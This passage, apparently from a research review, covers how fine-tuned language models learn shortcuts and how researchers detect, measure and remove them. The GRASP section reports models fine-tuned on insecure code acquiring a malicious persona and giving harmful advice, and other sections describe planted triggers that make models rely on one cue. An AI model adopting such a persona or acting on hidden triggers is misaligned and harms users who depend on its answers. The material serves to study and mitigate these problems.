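| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "never" | contradiction | −10.1 | yes | no |
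| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | contradiction | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

The last pattern shows that a negative result can be weak evidence that a shortcut is absent. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" nearly as much as removing a negation did, but only 27 distinct examples were available for the test, compared with 421 for negation. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. They still favour the view that the models do not rely on the pattern, but the data are also compatible with a real effect that the test missed. The reported percentages imply that the tenfold odds are based on only about six examples containing the pattern in the second statistical test.

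The nine verified patterns also describe fewer than nine shortcuts. Three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolutes, and one compares lengths. Researchers already knew about all three groups, so the result is a good check that the tool works but weak evidence that it finds shortcuts nobody suspects. The instructions to GPT-4o mention word overlap and length ratios as things a pattern could measure, and GPT-4o may have been trained on papers about MNLI.

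A separate test on toxic comments gives some idea of what the search misses. The dataset's builders had marked eight identity groups whose mention might mislead a classifier. The ten patterns UNMASK selected covered six of these groups, but not "male" or "female".

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the verified patterns to retrain the models. In the most successful version, they combined BERT with a small model that was given only the patterns, so that training rewarded BERT less for repeating what the patterns already predicted. This version also gave extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa.

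A large part of the shortcut survived. BERT's accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 19.3% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence repeats consecutive words from the first but does not follow from it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain required the search. With a simpler version of the retraining, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using patterns from UNMASK and 60.5% using a list of single words chosen by counting. The word-list score comes from only one training run, and scores varied considerably between runs.

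### What the null result for sentiment rules out

On sentiment, UNMASK again selected ten patterns for each dataset. BERT relied on none of those that occurred often enough to test. Removing the tested patterns changed the probability of the associated label by an average of only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDb. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since the patterns were lists of ordinary sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", which correlate with the label because they express it.

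The editing procedure makes such a result likely. To remove "excellent" and keep the review positive, GPT-4o has to leave or add other praise, which BERT can use instead. But the procedure does not guarantee this result. Removing insults such as "idiot" from toxic comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points in one run, although insults are also real evidence for the label. The sentiment experiment therefore shows that BERT did not depend heavily on those particular words.

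It provides no direct evidence about names, genres or written ratings, because none of them was among the twenty selected patterns. The omission of ratings is the most surprising. At the rate Ebert and colleagues reported for IMDb, a sample of 5,000 reviews should include about 600 with a rating, and a line of code can easily look for "8/10" or "9/10". If such a pattern occurred in 5% of positive reviews and 95% of the reviews containing it were positive, its odds ratio would be about 20, while the highest on the IMDb list is 6.67. A pattern that strong would probably have made the top ten, so either GPT-4o never proposed it or an early step discarded it.

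For rare names, sample size is a more serious problem. GPT-4o is instructed to look for patterns that recur in at least a few examples in the batch. A name in 0.3% of reviews would appear in about 15 of 5,000. Those 15 would be scattered over 125 batches, so on average fewer than one batch would contain the name twice.

The statistical test would also have difficulty detecting the name. About 1,500 examples are set aside for the second test, and the name would appear in four or five of them. Five occurrences, all with the same label, are about the minimum for significance at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple tests. If the name appeared in only 0.1% of examples, the expected number would be one or two. Yet names this rare misled GPT-2 in the experiment with planted actors.

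Other shortcuts could fail the later steps:

- A cue that always matches the label leaves no training examples with the cue and a different label. The comparison in the fourth step needs such examples, so as described it cannot test the most consistent cues.
- The mixed rule from the Ana Marsh example uses the director's name only in hedged reviews, which make up a tenth of the total. If removing her name shifted the probability by 25 points in those reviews and not at all in the others, the average would be 2.5 points, below the threshold of 3.
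- A formal or casual style does not fit into a line of code that checks for words or counts them. Ravuru and Srivastava list style, topic and meaning among the shortcuts that UNMASK cannot see.

UNMASK's null result therefore does not conflict with the earlier evidence that classifiers rely on written ratings, although that result and some of the earlier evidence both came from BERT models trained on IMDb. Ross and colleagues and Ebert and colleagues started with the model's predictions on individual reviews, whereas UNMASK started with patterns proposed from a sample of the data. Another training run of the same model might also rely on different words.

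The same ambiguity arose in another experiment, when they searched a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part of the dataset, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. They write that the search could not show whether that part had no surface cues or only cues that their code could not express.

Using a different language model for the proposals does not settle the matter either. On MNLI, the open model gpt-oss-120b proposed nine of the ten patterns that UNMASK had selected with GPT-4o. This suggests that the search is repeatable, but two language models trained on similar text could also overlook the same cues. (A later section considers how planted cues can help estimate the number of real ones a search has missed.)

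### The case for searching inside the model

UNMASK can test only shortcuts that a language model proposes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue for instead examining the internal workings of the model being tested. They point out that researchers have often discovered shortcuts by chance or intuition and then built tests to confirm them. If interpretability methods became reliable enough, developers could find shortcuts "without human discovery", measure how often the model uses them and repair them. They could do this even if the model answered every test question correctly, leaving no errors to count.

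One of their examples is a translation system whose training data mention only male doctors. Ordinary test data would not reveal whether the system confuses profession with gender, because they also lack female doctors. But an analyst who found that the system's internal representations of the two were entangled could predict trouble and write a test about a female doctor, even if nobody had thought of this confusion before.

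Lee and colleagues set three conditions for using interpretability this way. An explanation must be one that an experiment could refute, and it must hold up on different inputs and predict where the model will fail. Their translation example shows why this is hard. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, might be active for every doctor in the training data. It could represent "doctor" or "male", and no sentence in those data can separate the two because they always occur together. To decide between them, an analyst has to think of both possibilities and then find a sentence from outside the data. Looking inside the model therefore shares part of the problem with relying on passed tests, because several rules can fit the same results.

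Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three conditions and find that none clearly meets all of them. One family, sparse autoencoders, uses a second network to break a model's internal activity into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An analyst can read through the features without specifying a cue in advance, but the features depend on the data used to build the dictionary. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

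Other researchers disagree about how useful these dictionaries are. *Position* (2025) accepts that sparse autoencoders may do worse than simpler methods when the user already knows which concept to look for, but argues that they are still powerful for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations in existing models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found them promising at first for identifying spurious correlations, but then got similar results with simple methods without them. That weakens the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for searching inside models.

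In a small example of such a search, Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of the planted actors' names to a few attention heads, the parts of GPT-2 that move information between words. These heads pushed the prediction towards a label as soon as they detected the name, regardless of the rest of the review. Switching them off reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed the results on reviews with their original actors.

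The team then used this finding to build a method for scoring words. The method finds heads that push strongly towards either label and traces their output back to the words they attend to. It separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, but ran the model once per review instead of 3,000 times. On reviews without planted names, it was better than LIME and integrated gradients at finding the rating "4/10".

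The method found that rating without a list of suspected shortcuts, as supporters of interpretability hope such methods can. But Eshuijs and colleagues warn that it may mislead when a model takes the whole sentence into account, because information can collect at the final full stop and make the punctuation look important. The method also highlights words such as "good", so a person still has to decide which highlighted words the classifier should ignore.

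## Removing shortcuts without naming them

Search tools such as UNMASK are designed to name a shortcut so that a developer can repair it, and many repair methods need that name. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for example, a language model rewrites only the parts of a text that express the shortcut, such as the words that reveal gender in a biography, but someone first has to decide that gender is the shortcut. Several other methods aim to work without a name, using general assumptions about where shortcuts end up in a model's weights or which training examples contradict them.

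### Dropping the weak directions of an update

A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Sun and Troitskii wait until fine-tuning has finished and then edit the change it made to each matrix:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

They split this change, or update, into simple parts with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that works on any matrix:

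ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part, or direction, responds to one pattern in the matrix's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u). The number σ is the direction's strength, and the list runs from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii keep only a share of the directions, starting with the strongest, and add these to the base weights. The edit itself requires no retraining, new data or labels for the shortcut.

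Suppose the update to a sentiment model had only two directions, one of strength 3 that responds to opinions and one of strength 1 that responds to Ana Marsh's name. Keeping only the stronger direction would remove the name rule. If the strengths were reversed, it would keep the name rule and remove the response to opinions. The method therefore works only if shortcuts occupy the weaker directions. Sun and Troitskii suggest that they often do, because broadly useful patterns cause the largest weight changes and less consistent patterns cause smaller ones.

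They tested the idea on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B and on Gemma 3 1B. The datasets were MNLI, QQP, FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and CivilComments (online comments, where those that mention identity groups are more often labeled "toxic"). For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in the group gap that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. It ranged from 23% for Gemma on MNLI to 68% for the smaller Qwen model on CivilComments, and exceeded 30% in 11 of the 12. (The paper's abstract mentions a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.) So roughly a third of the gap or more remained in every combination.

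The ranking of the directions mattered. When Sun and Troitskii kept the weakest directions instead of the strongest on CivilComments, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping random directions gave results in between. This is evidence that the cut did more than make the update smaller.

Still, part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its base version, which had a smaller gap. The best results required dropping 80% to 95% of the directions. In the layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, it took 73% to 78% of the directions to account for 90% of the update's total squared strength, so keeping only the top 20% discards at least 30% of that total. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much of each reduction came from removing the shortcut selectively and how much from partly undoing the fine-tuning. The difference matters for unknown shortcuts, because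 returning to the base model cannot remove any that the base model already had.

### When fine-tuning adds only a shortcut

Sun and Troitskii also built a case in which they expected the method to fail. They put a fixed marker at the start of every negative IMDb training review and left the positive ones unmarked. In the test set, half the reviews of each kind carried the marker, so it no longer predicted the label.

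Before fine-tuning, the base model labelled about 87% to 88% of these test reviews correctly. Afterwards it scored about 51%, with a group gap of about 83 points, which implies it was right on more than 90% of reviews where the marker pointed to the correct label and on fewer than 10% where it pointed to the wrong one. Fine-tuning had introduced a shortcut into a recent model that could already do the task without it, and an in-distribution test would not have revealed the shortcut.

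Dropping weak directions could then only undo the fine-tuning. The base model could already judge reviews, and the marker predicted every training label, so Sun and Troitskii argue that the whole update encoded the marker. The strong directions held no separate task knowledge to keep. With 20% of the directions left, the smaller Qwen model's gap had fallen by only about 24%. With 5% left, accuracy reached 87% and the gap fell to about 4 points, but by then the developer had almost recovered the base model.

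This did not show in the weights, where the strengths of the directions followed nearly the same curve for the marker data as for the four ordinary datasets. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base version on unmarked reviews would probably have exposed the damage, even to someone who had never noticed the marker. A model that treats the marker as the sign of a negative review should label most unmarked reviews positive.

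### Why limiting the update in advance does not help

If a few strong directions are enough for the task, a developer might try to train only a few from the start. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources, does this by freezing the original weights and learning a small update to each matrix. Each update can have at most a fixed number of directions, called the rank.

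Sun and Troitskii trained LoRA models of ranks 16 to 256 on CivilComments. None was as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning while also having a clearly smaller gap. Some low-rank models had smaller gaps, but only because they had learned the task less well. Sun and Troitskii's explanation is that a limited update has to encode the task and the shortcut in the same few directions, so nobody can separate them later.

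Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) show in *LoRA Users Beware* how completely a LoRA model can come to depend on one cue. They inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class, then added dates to all 25,000 test texts. A model trained with the date in class 0 assigned 98.7% of the test texts to class 0, and one trained with the date in class 1 assigned 98.0% to class 1. A model trained without inserted dates split the texts 56% to 44%.

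The effect of rank depended on how prominent the cue was. When half the training texts contained a single inserted token, higher ranks made one small model rely on it more. When the insertions amounted to 10% of each text's length, higher ranks generally reduced the reliance. No rank is therefore safe for every cue, and a developer who does not know the cue cannot tell whether a higher rank will increase or reduce the model's reliance on it.

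Cleaning the data automatically did not solve the problem either. Salles and colleagues tried grammar checkers and paraphrasing by language models, but these tools could treat inserted names and numbers as real content and keep them.

### GRASP: blocking the strongest direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also look for the shortcut in the update, but at the other end of the ranking. Their method, GRASP, targets an unintended trait that runs through a whole dataset, such as the malicious persona that they think accompanies insecure code. It has three stages:

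1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. Find the strongest direction, u₁v₁ᵀ, in the update to each matrix, and discard the rest of the result.
3. Start again from the base model and fine-tune it a second time, removing the part of each training step that lies along the direction found in stage 2.

If g is the gradient, the adjustment that training computes from the current examples, stage 3 replaces it with

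g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

where ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ measures how much of g lies along the blocked direction. The base weights keep whatever they already had along it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer this to deleting the direction altogether, because the model may need it for the task. The same choice means that GRASP leaves any reliance from pretraining in place.

They prove that stage 2 finds the trait if three assumptions hold:

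- In every example, the trait pushes the weights along the same direction, and only the size of the push varies. Call its average size a.
- The task's average push, of total size t, spreads about equally over r directions. Differences between individual examples average out.
- The trait's push is much larger than the task's and than the remaining noise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pretrained model had no reason to associate the trait with the task, since training then has to create the link.

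Write u_S and v_S for the trait's true output and input patterns. The theorem states that

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2t/(a√r) − noise

The left side is 1 for a perfect match, and the noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof uses the fact that the task can add or subtract at most t/√r along any single direction. The trait's direction therefore has a strength of at least a − t/√r. The strongest direction is at least that strong, and the task contributes at most t/√r of its strength, so the trait contributes at least a − 2t/√r. Dividing by a gives the bound.

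If the trait's push is five times the task's and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9, apart from noise. If the two pushes are equal and the task covers four directions, the lower bound on the match is zero.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three tasks. The first two measure misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to general questions. The third measures how often a model trained on mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit gives right-leaning answers on other political topics.

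| Training data | Unwanted answers, ordinary | Unwanted answers, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Reddit financial posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

For code, the task score is the share of completions with a security flaw, because the model was trained to write such code. For medicine, it measures how closely the answers follow the instructions behind the bad advice. Leaving out incoherent answers lowers the 59.1% for code to 4.0%, so the original problem was smaller than it appears in the table. GRASP removed the problem whether or not incoherent answers are counted. It also did better than a version that used labelled examples to find the direction and left 9.8% of answers misaligned after two passes through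 the data.

The political result is weaker. Before fine-tuning, 33.6% of the answers leaned right, so GRASP removed a little more than half of the shift. The GRASP model had a higher task score than the other fine-tuned model, but both gave less substantial financial advice than the base model, which scored 1.69.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose tasks on which their assumptions plausibly hold. On other data, stage 2 would still return a strongest direction, even if it represented nothing unwanted. They recommend checking that the first direction is clearly stronger than the rest. On average, it was 2.3 times as strong as the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times as strong in the political one. But a simple task could also produce one dominant direction, so this check cannot show whether the direction is a shortcut or the skill the developer wants. They suggest that users inspect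 the direction and judge whether it is worth removing, but users then still face part of the problem of naming the shortcut.

### Two methods that disagree about where to look

The two teams' findings can both be right. The malicious persona accompanied every example of insecure code, while word overlap gives the wrong answer on some question pairs, and the model can learn to use real evidence instead. One team also used LoRA, while the other used ordinary fine-tuning. Neither tested its method on the other's kind of shortcut.

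Sun and Troitskii's cut always keeps the strongest direction, so it would keep a persona stored there. On QQP, the strongest direction may serve the task, in which case GRASP would block useful learning. Without some idea of the shortcut, a developer has little basis for choosing between the two methods.

Neither method suits the mixed rule in the Ana Marsh example. GRASP requires a shortcut to push the weights the same way in every example, but Marsh's name matters only in hedged reviews. The shortcut might well end up in a weak direction, but so might the ability to interpret hedged reviews, since so few training reviews need it. Dropping the weak directions could then remove both.

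### What invariant risk minimisation assumes

Invariant risk minimisation, which Grunenwald and colleagues tested with actors' names, looks for evidence in the differences between datasets instead of in the weights. For a model f, it minimises the sum over all datasets e of

R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²

R_e is the average loss on dataset e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the model's outputs by w makes its predictions more or less confident. If a small change in confidence would lower the loss on one dataset, the slope is not zero and the penalty is positive.

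Suppose Marsh's name gives the right label for 95% of the reviews in one dataset and 75% in another of the same size. A model that uses only the name does best overall with 85% confidence, which is too low for the first dataset and too high for the second, so both add to the penalty. A model that relies on the opinions expressed in the reviews and is right 96% of the time in both datasets has no penalty if it uses 96% confidence throughout.

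This method works only if the shortcut's reliability varies between the datasets while the real evidence stays equally reliable. Grunenwald and colleagues created this variation when they added the actors' names. They also kept the proportions of the labels the same in both datasets. If one dataset had a much higher proportion of positive reviews, the best predictions could differ between the datasets for a legitimate reason, and the penalty would reduce accuracy.

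Grunenwald and colleagues also trained models to predict people's professions from short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, the method raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% when the usual link between gender and profession was reversed. The link was already in the biographies, but the researchers sorted them by gender to make it stronger in one training set than in the other. A developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut can only use ready-made divisions, such as websites or dates. The researchers cite earlier work on MNLI in which dividing the data by its existing genres had limited benefit, while divisions built around a known bias worked better.

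The penalty's strength, λ, creates another difficulty. The table shows how the actors' names affected accuracy as λ increased. "Accuracy lost" is the drop when a review receives the name associated with the opposite label. A negative number means that the misleading name made the model more accurate.

| Training | Accuracy over all test conditions | Accuracy lost, negative reviews | Accuracy lost, positive reviews | Average loss |
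|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 points | 15.1 points | 18.6 points |
| λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

The average loss improved between λ = 75 and λ = 100, although both names affected the model more at λ = 100. The misleading name did more harm in negative reviews, but its effect reversed in positive reviews, so the two effects partly cancelled out in the average. Choosing λ by the average alone would have led to the wrong setting, even though the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves.

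### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a weak model to find training examples that contradict shortcuts. They assume that a small model will learn the easy cues first and fail on the exceptions. Their method, InterpoLL, trains such a model and collects the examples it gets wrong. When the main model trains on an example that the weak model got right, InterpoLL mixes in the representation of an exception with the same label:

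z = (1 − λ) × (ordinary example) + λ × (exception)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the ordinary example always contributes at least half. The mixture keeps the features that support the label in both texts and weakens features that occur in only one. The table shows BERT's accuracy with ordinary training and with InterpoLL.

| Training data | In-distribution test | Test that penalises a known shortcut |
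|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.9% → 84.6% | 62.4% → 75.6% |
| FEVER | 88.4% → 87.8% | 55.9% → 68.7% |
| QQP | 90.2% → 89.8% | 33.8% → 56.9% |

Scores rose substantially on shortcut tests and fell by at most 0.6 points on ordinary ones. The QQP model scored 56.9% on PAWS, below the roughly 69% it would get by always answering "not duplicate", so it probably still relied on word overlap.

Korakakis and colleagues also tested how easily another program could recover three known cues from the MNLI model's representations, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. The scores hardly changed. For word overlap, the score fell from 2.9 to 2.7. The model may have learned to use the cue less while still representing it.

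InterpoLL can also go wrong when the weak model's mistakes have a different cause. Suppose the weak model in the Marsh example reads only plain opinions. It would misclassify four hedged reviews, and her name points to the right label in all four. InterpoLL would then treat those four as exceptions and mix their features, including her name, into ordinary reviews with the same label, which could strengthen the shortcut.

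In *Models Know Their Shortcuts*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) address models already in use, whose original training data may not be available. Their method, Shortcut Guardrail, uses gradients to find the words that most influence a biased model. It then trains a small LoRA module to keep the model's representation of a text similar when individual words are missing. They report better overall and worst-group accuracy on sentiment, toxicity and sentence-pair tasks when the data changed.

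The method handles only shortcuts tied to individual words, not cues such as a formal style. The most influential words can also be real evidence, such as "not" or "amazing", so making a model less sensitive to them could do harm.

### Tuning and scoring with known shortcuts

These methods avoid naming a shortcut during the repair, but the researchers often needed a known one to choose the settings. Sun and Troitskii selected the share of directions to keep by measuring the known group gap at each level, and the best share varied from 5% to 20%. In the actor-name study, accuracy was highest with a penalty of λ = 10 when names appeared in 10% of the training reviews, but with 25 or 50 when they appeared in 25%. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot measure its gap or frequency and would have to guess the settings.

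Most of the evidence that these methods work also came from known shortcuts. If a method reduces a QQP model's gap for word overlap, the developer still doesn't know whether the model relies less on how often a question appears in the dataset. The same is true of adding PAWS to the training data. The developer also can't assume a similar reduction for both shortcuts, because the same operation removed 23% of the gap in one of Sun and Troitskii's combinations and 68% in another, even though they chose the best setting for each.

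Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL on GLUE-X, which evaluates models on data from sources they weren't trained on and doesn't mark the examples that contradict a shortcut. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 69.3% to 72.4%, and every task improved. This makes it less likely that the method helps only with the cues its designers had in mind. But the models could have improved by relying less on shortcuts or by making better use of real evidence, and accuracy does not measure how many of the remaining errors come from shortcuts.

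## Estimating how much shortcut reliance remains

Developers can measure the effect of a suspected feature by comparing groups of texts. For features that nobody has identified, they can only estimate how much the search has missed, using methods that ecologists and software testers developed for similar problems.

### Comparing groups of texts

The group gap compares accuracy on test texts where the shortcut gives the right answer with accuracy on those where it doesn't. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when the texts are divided more finely. The table shows both measures for the mixed rule from the Ana Marsh example, which uses the director's name only when a review is hedged. The calculations assume that the 100 new reviews fall into four equal groups and that three of the rule's five errors are on reviews that mention her.

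| Group of 25 reviews | Her name suggests | Mixed rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, positive | the right label | 100% |
| Marsh, negative | the wrong label | 88% |
| No Marsh, positive | the wrong label | 92% |
| No Marsh, negative | the right label | 100% |

The group gap is 10 points, and worst-group accuracy is 88%. Worst-group accuracy measures how the model does on the group it handles worst, but it counts errors of every kind. The rule that uses only opinions makes two errors in each half of these reviews. If both errors in one half fall in the same group, its worst-group accuracy is 92%. That is only one fewer error than the mixed rule makes in its worst group, although the opinion rule uses no shortcut.

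The accuracy gap and worst-group accuracy are both unreliable when groups are small. With 50 reviews in each half and an accuracy of about 95%, the gap has a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points from chance alone. With 1,000 in each half, it is about 1 point. Worst-group accuracy also tends to exaggerate the problem in small groups, because the lowest of several scores is likely to be low partly by chance.

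A gap between groups can also overstate reliance when one group is harder for some other reason. For example, one of the word-overlap tests that Joshi and colleagues used contains rare grammatical constructions. The gap can understate reliance when a feature shifts the model's probabilities without changing its answers. Counterfactual edits, such as those in UNMASK, measure that shift directly.

### Bias@C: the effect of a concept

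A shortcut may depend on a concept that reviewers mention in many different words. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of "food", which includes "salsa" and "Thai steak". They used ChatGPT to label which texts mention a concept. Its labels for "service" in restaurant reviews agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time.

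Their measure, Bias@C, compares accuracy with and without the concept, separately for each label:

Δ₁ = accuracy on positive texts with the concept − accuracy on positive texts without it

Δ₀ = accuracy on negative texts with the concept − accuracy on negative texts without it

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

A positive score suggests that the concept pushes the model towards "positive", and a negative score suggests that it pushes the model towards "negative". With more than two labels, the researchers average the difference over all pairs of labels. For the mixed rule, Bias@C is (100 − 92) − (88 − 100) = 20 points. This is twice the group gap, as it always is with two labels when the four groups count equally.

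The table shows Bias@C for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and for Llama 2 7B. "Biased" means that, of the training texts with the concept, the researchers kept only those with the more common sentiment. The more common sentiment was negative for service on Yelp and positive for the others. CeBaB is a set of restaurant reviews.

| Dataset and concept | DistilBERT, original data | DistilBERT, biased data | Llama 2, original data | Llama 2, biased data |
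|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoes, style | 11.6 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| IMDb, music | 12.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Yelp, food | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Yelp, service | 2.4 | −3.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| CeBaB, food | −0.7 | 14.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The columns for original data describe the results of ordinary fine-tuning on widely used datasets, unlike most of the experiments with planted cues. Zhou, Xu and colleagues looked at only two or three frequent concepts in each dataset and still found some large scores. The effect of "music" was hard to see in overall accuracy. DistilBERT scored 88.9% on reviews that mention music and 91.6% on those that don't. The gap was this small because fewer errors on positive reviews partly offset the extra errors on negative ones.

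Biased training lowered DistilBERT's score for "music" when it should have raised it, so a difference of a few points between two training runs may mean little. The researchers tried to repair the models by balancing the data with new reviews in which ChatGPT had inserted the concept. This lowered DistilBERT's average absolute score over eight concepts from 4.9 to 2.7 points, and its score for "music" from 12.1 to about 4, but it raised Llama 2's score for "music" from 5.4 to 8.0.

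A high Bias@C does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut either. If people who praise a film's music also tend to write more enthusiastic reviews, those reviews are easier to classify and the score rises, even if the model ignores the word "music" and related words.

### Severity on data from another source

A shortcut that a model relies on may do little harm. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, rate the severity of shortcuts by testing the model on out-of-distribution data. Their method first finds candidates by masking the words of a text one at a time, from least to most important, until the prediction changes. The words still unmasked just before the change are the trigger. In one example, "don't like" is the trigger for the prediction "negative".

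Each trigger then receives three scores:

- **Generality** is the share of out-of-distribution texts containing the trigger to which the model gives the associated label.
- **In-distribution accuracy** is how often that label is right when the model gives it to texts from the original source that contain the trigger.
- **Change in F1** is the model's F1 score on out-of-distribution texts with the trigger minus its F1 score on all out-of-distribution texts.

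A trigger counts as a shortcut if its generality is above 50%, its in-distribution accuracy is above 70%, and F1 falls by more than 5 points. The table shows results for two RoBERTa models. The sentiment model was trained on tweets, and its second test set was Amazon reviews. The sentence-pair model was trained on MNLI, and its second test set was ANLI, a harder dataset of the same kind.

| Trigger and label | Generality | In-distribution accuracy | Change in F1 |
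|---|---|---|---|
| "worst", negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Perfect", positive | 96.0% | 88.6% | −12.9 |
| "Excellent", positive | 96.2% | 100% | −7.2 |
| "not" in the second sentence, contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" in the second sentence, neither | 64.1% | 100% | −6.5 |

Haraguchi and colleagues use generality as a proxy for severity, but the two don't always match. "Not" has the lowest generality in the table but by far the largest drop in F1. High generality can even be a good sign, since most reviews containing "worst" are probably negative.

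The drop in F1 is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it does not show that the trigger caused the errors. Many neutral Amazon reviews mix praise with complaints, and a review containing "worst" may be hard to classify whatever the model relies on. F1 also depends on the mix of labels, which differs between reviews with and without the word. The method found a pattern that its designers had not seen reported before, the link between "soon" and "neither". But it skips any trigger that occurs in fewer than 100 out-of-distribution texts, so it could not rate a rare director's name. It also does not cover patterns such as word overlap.

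### When nobody knows the topics

Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, estimate how much a dataset's subject matter could reveal about the class labels when nobody has listed the subjects. Their task was to distinguish European Parliament speeches originally given in German from speeches translated into German from Spanish. A classifier should use traces of translation, but it could also use Spanish place names.

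They had software sort 42,000 paragraphs into topics without seeing the labels. They then calculated how many paragraphs someone would get right by always guessing the more common label in each topic:

alignment = (1/N) · Σ (number of paragraphs with the topic's more common label)

N is the total number of paragraphs, and the sum runs over all topics. If two topics are the same size, and one is three quarters original while the other is three quarters translated, the alignment is 0.75. Sorting the 100 original film reviews by whether they mention Ana Marsh gives an alignment of (47 + 48)/100 = 0.95, which is the accuracy of the name rule.

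In the speeches, alignment was highest with 207 topics, at 0.62. About half the paragraphs were translations, so guessing without any information would give 0.50. Borah and colleagues call 0.62 a "topic floor" and recommend using it instead of 0.50 as the baseline for this dataset. Some of the difference between the two numbers is due to chance, because even random labels are slightly uneven within each topic. With 207 topics of about 200 paragraphs each, they would give an alignment of about 0.53.

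The topic floor measures a signal in the data that a classifier may not use. Borah and colleagues found that BERT can learn to recognise the topics, so they consider it prudent to assume it uses them. They also call 0.62 an upper bound on how well topic predicts the label, but the bound holds only for the topics the software found. A finer or different set of topics might predict the label better.

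They then tested one suspected shortcut by masking the names of people, places and organisations. BERT's accuracy fell from 92% to about 89%, which suggests that names contributed only about 3 points. The true figure may be higher, because the software that found the names caught only 42% of them in a human-annotated sample. A version of BERT given only grammatical categories instead of words still scored 78%, which means much of the task can be done without information about the topic.

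### Good calibration does not rule out shortcuts

A model's confidence may not reveal its shortcuts, even when the model is well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 95% of the texts it labels with 95% confidence. The rule that uses only Ana Marsh's name has no calibration error on the original reviews if it always reports 95% confidence. On the new reviews, it is right only half the time, so its calibration error rises to 45 percentage points.

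Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this combination in five fine-tuned models and eight datasets. They grouped predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if any of its three most influential words was also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label.

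On AG News, a dataset of news stories labeled by subject, all five models had a calibration error of only 0.01, and 92% to 97% of their predictions counted as using shortcuts. But that count includes predictions based on words that are real evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review or "President" in a story about world affairs. The share of predictions that depend on a spurious cue could be far smaller.

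Bihani and Rayz also report that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence for this is weak. On a hate-speech dataset, the same count was 92% to 95%, but the calibration error was 0.36 to 0.48. Their figures for SST-2 are also hard to interpret. An error of about 0.45 with an F1 score above 90% would require the models to assign barely more than 50% probability to nearly every correct answer, which is unusual for fine-tuned models. The study supports the narrower point that good calibration and heavy use of label-related words can occur together.

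### What a clean random sample rules out

The remaining estimates concern shortcuts that nobody has identified. They use invented numbers of tests, failures and shortcuts unless the text names a source.

Suppose a tester draws n random texts from those the model will receive and finds no failure of the kind in question. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

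p = 3/n

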